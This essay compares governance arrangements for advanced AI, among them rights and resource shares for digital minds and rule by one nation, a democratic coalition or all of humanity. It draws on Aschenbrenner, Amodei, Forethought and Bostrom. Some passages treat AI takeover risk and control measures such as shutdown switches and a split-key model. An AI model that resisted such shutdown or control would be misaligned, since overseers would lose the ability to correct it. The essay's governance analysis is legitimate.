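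A guaranteed share of resources might protect digital minds better than a few votes. On the figures in the first example, trustees who controlled 1% of all resources on behalf of digital minds could buy them decent treatment everywhere with about a tenth of that share. But the trustees would have to be honest, and somebody would have to choose them. A more modest option, which the newsletter attributes to David Veldran, is a minimal safeguard against extreme harm. The law already protects children and animals without giving them all the rights of an adult.

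### Sharing resources and rights

Humans and digital minds may have little reason to fight over resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to digital minds that are extremely efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as getting everything, since 0.01% would still be two million galaxies if there are 20 billion.

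The harder problem is keeping either side from taking the other's share later. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. They acknowledge that engineering someone's consent in advance may be wrong. A tyrant could also use the technique to create billions of loyal voters.

MacAskill describes a range of possible rights for AI, from humans owning digital minds as they own software today, to digital minds owning themselves, earning wages, holding property and voting. He doesn't say which arrangement would be best, but he expects people to take digital rights too lightly. Companies that profit from owning AI systems have a reason to train them not to ask for rights.

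He does see some advantages in giving AI systems a right to good treatment and to payment for their work. These rights would benefit the systems if they have moral status, and would give them less reason to try to take over. But a country that granted such rights alone would put its companies at a disadvantage, so he thinks the policy would probably need an international agreement, which would be very hard to enforce. The right to payment could also be worth little. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if owners keep making copies, wages could fall to the bare cost of running a digital mind, leaving workers nothing to spend on better treatment. Limits on copying would then affect wages as well as votes.

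Granting digital minds too many rights too early could make it harder for humans to keep control. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio fears that legal rights could prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. MacAskill would make early decisions about AI rights explicitly temporary. That would let people correct the mistake of granting too many rights or too few, but digital minds could lose their protection at each renewal.

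### Rulers who protect what the public would not

A sole ruler can impose protections that most people would reject. Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled Japan as shogun from 1680 to 1709, issued many laws against harming animals. They were especially strict about dogs, and officials executed some offenders. Many people resented the laws, and his successor repealed most of them soon after Tsunayoshi died. A ruler with advanced AI could make such protections permanent, or permanently withhold them if indifferent to animals.

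If people who care about digital minds lose every vote and can't buy protection for them, a randomly chosen ruler with a 1% chance of caring is the better option. In general, a ruler is better only if that 1% is higher than the chance that a broader public would protect digital minds by law or sell protection to those who care. The public's chance could easily exceed 1%, but it might not if the public refuses all payment.

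Spreading ownership also makes abuse harder to find, because inspecting eight billion owners would take far more work than inspecting one. Suppose the carers buy protection everywhere, but one owner in 1,000 secretly breaks the agreement. About 0.1% of digital minds then live badly, compared with an average of 99% under a random ruler. The agreement would be better on most moral views, but the random ruler could be better on a view where the first small amount of suffering causes most of the harm, because the ruler has a 1% chance of protecting every digital mind.

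A common government could inspect every owner's computers while leaving the resources divided among many owners. It could also tax the people who care about digital minds to compensate everyone else, whereas sovereign owners could take those people's money and still refuse inspections.

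## Rule by one nation, a democratic coalition or all of humanity

No government today could inspect or tax everyone who holds a share of the future, and there may still be none that could when somebody builds AI powerful enough to decide what happens to the galaxies. One country, perhaps with a few allies, will probably build such AI first. Among people who expect this, some want that country to be a democracy with a long lead, while others want to include as much of the world as possible from the start.

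### The case for a democratic lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence well before China does. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

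He also wants a long lead for safety. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to check that its AI was trustworthy. He doubts that a treaty could provide time for such checks. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain permanent supremacy within months.

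Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts free societies to experiment and correct their mistakes. This applies the hedging argument for pluralism to geopolitics. It is a good reason to keep autocrats from winning, but not a reason to exclude the people they rule, since including those people's values would broaden the hedge.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants a democratic coalition to lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that a balance of power between several states with advanced AI would not be enough, because each could still repress its own people. He thinks a dominant coalition could keep autocracies in check and limit how they use AI at home. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat and democracies that are strong in AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data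 centres and of AI companies like his own. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rules out mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend each other. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them.)

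In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure were on track, but no coordinated democratic coalition had formed, and US export controls had loosened.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a contest between nations helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner describes. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to deal with the great threats of the 20th century because they treated those threats as matters of national security instead of dangers to all humanity. The objection is about what leaders do when they believe they are in a race, so it could be right even if Aschenbrenner is right about the military stakes.

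### How much values differ between countries

If one nation already contained nearly all of humanity's moral diversity, little of that diversity would be lost if that nation won. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) measured how far this is true using 87,882 people's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs and attitudes. For each question, it calculated how much of the variation in answers lies between countries rather than between people in the same country. *Differences in work values* (2014) did the same for attitudes to work and found that about 85% of the variation is within countries.

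The last column of the table uses the effective-number formula. Under this formula, a very large group counts as at most 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation between members.

| Subject | Variation between countries | Independent people one nation counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 11 |
| Economic values | 13% | 8 |
| Work | About 15% | 7 |
| Corruption, migration | 17% | 6 |
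| Religion | 26% | 4 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 3 |

Even on religion and sexuality, people's views vary more within countries than between them. Some of the variation between countries reflects different circumstances rather than moral disagreement. For example, people in one country may report more corruption than people in another because their officials take more bribes.

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries, with people nearly everywhere giving high importance to autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity showed a pattern suggesting that people within each country share a distinct outlook. That exception could matter a great deal, because a public that values conformity may be quicker to ban what a minority wants to do with its galaxies.

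Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On “Nationology”* that such percentages make nations look less distinct than they are. Individual answers contain a lot of random noise, which averages out across a nation. Suppose 10% of the variation in a survey lies between countries and 90% within them, but half of the 90% is noise. Without the noise, differences between countries account for 10 of the remaining 55 points, or 18%, and one nation counts as between five and six independent people instead of ten.

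The percentages may also change over time. Greenfield (2013) believes that Fischer and Schwartz would have found larger differences between countries a few decades earlier, before cities, schooling and the internet made countries more alike and the people within them more varied. But Palikot and colleagues cite newer findings that values of tolerance and self-expression have diverged between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have grown more alike. If so, a coalition of rich democracies is less diverse than the same number of countries picked at random.

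An effective number of ten lowers expected value only a little if the value curve flattens smoothly. Suppose 10% of humanity has good values, this percentage varies between nations enough for r to be 0.1, and value is the square root of the share of people with good values. If the national percentages follow a beta distribution, which here makes low percentages the most common and higher ones steadily rarer, rule by the citizens of a random nation has an expected value of 0.28, compared with 0.32 for all of humanity and 0.10 for a random sole ruler. If r is 0.3, as it is for sexuality, the expected value for a random nation falls to 0.22.

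### Rare aims

The effective number of power holders is the wrong measure for rare aims. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, who wants to fill the galaxies with flourishing lives, and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, who wants to use them for something worthless. In Forethought's auction model, rule by ten random people has an expected value of 0.001. Rule by a nation of 100 million, with about 10,000 people of each kind, has an expected value of 0.50, the same as rule by all of humanity. Although the nation counts as only ten people in averaging, it has a thousand times as many people as a group needs to reach this plateau.

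This no longer holds if the nation has no bodhisattvas. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 people in a tenth of the world's nations and are absent elsewhere, while rivals make up 1 in 10,000 people everywhere. A random nation then has a 10% chance of scoring 0.91 and otherwise scores zero, so its expected value is 0.09, compared with 0.50 still for all of humanity. But country would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in who is a bodhisattva, so the formula would count one nation as more than 1,000 independent people. A survey could therefore find almost no difference between nations on an aim that nobody has in nine out of ten of them.

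Whether this happens depends on where rare aims come from. Those that come from quirks of individual psychology should appear in every large nation, but those that come from a religious or philosophical tradition may be concentrated in a few places. Most Jains, for example, whose religion forbids harming even insects, live in India. But tens of thousands live in the United States, and a large country with many immigrants probably has at least a few followers of most traditions. A small country, or one that persecutes minorities, is more likely to have no followers of some traditions.

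### Citizens, governments and companies

These results assume that a nation's citizens rule, each with a share to trade. But people who talk about a country winning the race often mean that its government or leading company wins. The next table applies the auction model to people who act on their own values, assuming that each of the two rare aims is held by 1 in 10,000 people, spread evenly around the world.

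| Who holds power | Number of people | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One head of government | 1 | 0.0001 |
| The heads of nine allied governments | 9 | 0.0009 |
| One government's 30 top officials, or a company's 30 top managers | 30 | 0.003 |
| The heads of all 193 UN member states | 193 | 0.02 |
| One nation's citizens | 300 million | 0.50 |
| All of humanity | 8 billion | 0.50 |

In this model, whether power reaches ordinary citizens matters far more than how many countries take part. A council of all the world's heads of government would do much worse than the citizens of a single large democracy.

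Elected leaders do not act only on their own values, because they need votes, taxes and soldiers. But secrecy can weaken these checks, even in wartime democracies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the work people do.) Forethought warns that even a democracy could well become autocratic once it no longer needs human workers or soldiers. Forethought would accept a lead by one country only if power within that country were spread out, for example among several AI companies, and there were strong protections against a takeover.

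A coalition might make a slide into dictatorship less likely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) points out that each member would fear the others and demand checks on them. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a majority of a group of them is much less likely to want dictatorship than one leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five do is about 0.1%. But the leaders' ambitions may not be independent, since political movements spread across borders, and the figure applies only if the nine have equal votes.

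### What Intelsat's allies could block

Forethought's proposed coalition would give its members very unequal votes. The proposal copies the satellite project Intelsat, whose history William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examined in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The United States could have built a global satellite network alone. It chose partners mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one power would have undermined that aim. Under the first agreements, signed in 1964, it had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes, which the United States could get only with some European support. If members could not agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to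 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The version for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The 0.1% figure does not apply to other decisions, because one country's leader could make them.

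Voting rights would also give the other members little power if the United States could seize the AI. The proposal therefore puts half the data centres in other member countries and gives every founder's leaders a switch that can shut down any of them. It also splits the encrypted model between the founders, so that nobody can run it unless two-thirds of them agree. These safeguards might not work against a superintelligence that one member already controlled, so it is important to install them early.

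The United States, Intelsat's dominant member, later gave up power on schedule. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company. But the United States had promised to renegotiate, still wanted its allies' goodwill, and could not use satellites to rule them. Forethought's draft treaty would keep its temporary terms for up to five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. Five years could be too long if AI improves so quickly that one member no longer needs the others.

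### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in companies that people and governments anywhere can buy shares in. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could each own up to perhaps 20%. The host country would still regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

He argues that worldwide share ownership would be more inclusive than a national project. A project for Americans alone would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.96 for a national project, even if all Americans have equal stakes, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

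When a fraction *f* of humanity shares everything equally and the rest get nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *f*. The nine founding countries of the proposed AGI project have about 9% of the world's people, so if all their citizens held equal stakes, the coefficient would be 0.91, about the same as for share ownership. If every country with free and fair elections joined, the coalition would have over two billion people and the coefficient would be below 0.75. By this measure, selling shares is fairer than rule by one nation but less fair than a broad democratic coalition that treats its citizens equally.

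For rare aims, the number of shareholders matters more than equality between them. Many millions of people own shares, which is plenty in the auction model as long as large owners don't hold worse values than small ones. But few of those owners are poor, so a tradition whose followers are mostly poor could end up with very little. Bostrom suggests that charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

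### People who live under autocracies

A coalition of democracies excludes the almost six billion people who live without free and fair elections, but admitting their governments may not give those people a say. If a dictator joins and casts votes on behalf of a billion people, the coalition gains only one power holder, who probably has worse values than a random citizen. As Amodei notes, the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does.

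Aschenbrenner proposes that once the democracies are clearly going to win, they tell China that if it accepts limits on weapons and AI, they will give it a share of the peaceful benefits and not interfere in its affairs. This guarantee of noninterference would help prevent a last desperate attack, but it would also leave the Chinese people, perhaps permanently, with no way to claim their share from the party that rules them. Amodei's coalition would at least require its members to reject AI-powered repression, though it promises nothing to people whose rulers refuse to join.

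Forethought's AGI proposal sets aside 5% of the project to be divided by population among countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models. China, with 17% of the world's people, would receive about 1% of the project. That share would go to its government, which would also cast the votes for any further share China bought as a member. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI.

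A coalition could instead hold a share in trust for each person living under an autocracy, until they could use it without fear. In the meantime, the trustees would have to guess what these people wanted, and they might be reluctant to give up their position. Surveys could help, and the World Values Survey already interviews people in several autocracies, but respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. An autocrat might also see the trust as a plan to overthrow him, and fight harder to avoid losing.

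The alternative is to wait for autocracies to change, but advanced AI could let their rulers make themselves impossible to remove. A coalition that expected to admit the people of these countries later would have to prevent this in the meantime.

### Shared goods that stop at the border

Widening the group can also change what people agree to fund together. Suppose everyone values a dollar spent on a private project at 1, a dollar spent on their own nation's glory at 0.01, and a dollar spent on a good for everyone at 0.001. If all 300 million citizens of a nation make a binding agreement to give up a dollar each, each citizen values the total at 3 million if it is spent on national glory but only 300,000 if it is spent on the good for everyone, so they choose national glory.

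If all eight billion people can make a binding agreement, the universal good brings each of them 8 million per dollar, so they would choose it. A coalition of two billion would get only 2 million per dollar from the universal good, so its members would still prefer their separate national deals. On these numbers, the coalition needs more than three billion people before its members would prefer the universal good.

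Rule by one nation would lead to a better future if its people wanted only a limited amount of glory. A few galaxies full of monuments might satisfy them, leaving the rest for the universal good. And if people care mainly about their own nation because other nations threaten it, they might become less nationalistic once their nation had won and was secure. But if their wish for national glory keeps growing with their resources, the nation could spend nearly everything on something that only its own citizens value.

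### Rivals outside and delays inside

States that expect to lose everything have reason to race, steal the technology or attack, and war could do far more harm than having a less diverse group of power holders. Aschenbrenner himself expects that states will at first have strong incentives to strike a rival's AI data centres before the rival gets too far ahead. Forethought notes that some countries might threaten cyberattacks or even war if the United States tried to build AGI alone.

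A leading country can reduce these dangers by giving outsiders benefits they could lose. In Forethought's proposal, countries that stop training the most advanced models get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the proceeds, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse are excluded from all trade in AI products. Bostrom would let rivals buy shares in the leading company, so that they would gain if it succeeded. Both offers depend on the winner keeping its promises when others can no longer enforce them.

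Forethought thinks that sharing with China would be in America's interest, because 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. That is true for people with diminishing values, who value each additional gain less than the last. Someone with linear values would be indifferent between the two and would agree to share only because the deal made war or a reckless race less likely.

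Countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines are in a stronger position than other outsiders because the leading country needs their products. Europeans considered building a rival satellite system in the 1960s but lacked the technology, so they accepted the best terms they could get. Forethought expects the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to have much more influence over AI, at least until the leading country can make everything itself.

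Negotiations take longer with more countries. A small group negotiated Intelsat's first agreements in about two years, and the permanent ones took twice as long. Large coalitions may also be harder to keep together. In the 1970s Intelsat began to compete with members' domestic satellite systems, and later with regional ones. After the Cold War the United States lost much of its reason to support the organisation, which became a private company in 2001. A breakaway superintelligence project would be more dangerous than a breakaway satellite network because it could restart the race. According to Forethought, a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a democratic coalition and more likely to include China, but also less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

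### Which facts would favour each option

An invented example shows how these effects could weigh against each other. Suppose the future is worth 0.40 if one nation's citizens stay in control, 0.45 if a coalition's citizens do, and 0.50 if all of humanity does. It is worth 0.05 if a small group seizes control, which has a 30% chance of happening under one nation and a 10% chance under each of the other two arrangements. If countries try to negotiate and fail, they race, and the future is worth 0.10.

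Rule by a single nation then has an expected value of 0.295, compared with 0.41 for an established coalition and 0.455 for an established global arrangement. Trying to form a coalition is better than rule by a single nation if the attempt has more than a 63% chance of success. Once a coalition is secure, risking it to form a global arrangement is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 87%. Roughly two-thirds of the coalition's advantage over the single nation comes from the lower risk of a takeover, and the rest comes from the extra diversity.

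Having one nation lead therefore looks best if time is very short, the nation's courts and legislature could stop its leaders from using AI to stay in power, and its people include supporters of nearly every rare aim. It looks much worse if the nation's government would run the project in secret.

The case for a coalition depends on whether allies could stop the strongest member from acting alone. If they controlled chips or had a working shutdown switch, that would be good evidence that they could. If the strongest member could build everything at home and ignore the others' votes, the coalition would in practice be rule by one nation.

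Including all of humanity becomes more valuable if important aims are concentrated in the countries that would otherwise be left out, if people care so little about universal goods that only a deal among billions of people could fund them, or if excluded states could do serious damage. It also requires that people under autocracies have some way to use their shares without their rulers' permission.

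Countries could start with a small coalition and admit others later, as Intelsat did and as Amodei proposes. If talks with the rest of the world failed, the members would fall back on their coalition instead of a race. But newcomers dilute the founders' power. If nine equal members admit a tenth, each loses a tenth of its share, which is a real loss for a member with linear values unless the newcomer brings security or useful trades. Intelsat limited newcomers to 17% of the votes in its early years. Once they had won, founders would have even less reason to be generous, so they would need to bind themselves to fair terms of admission while they still needed outside help.
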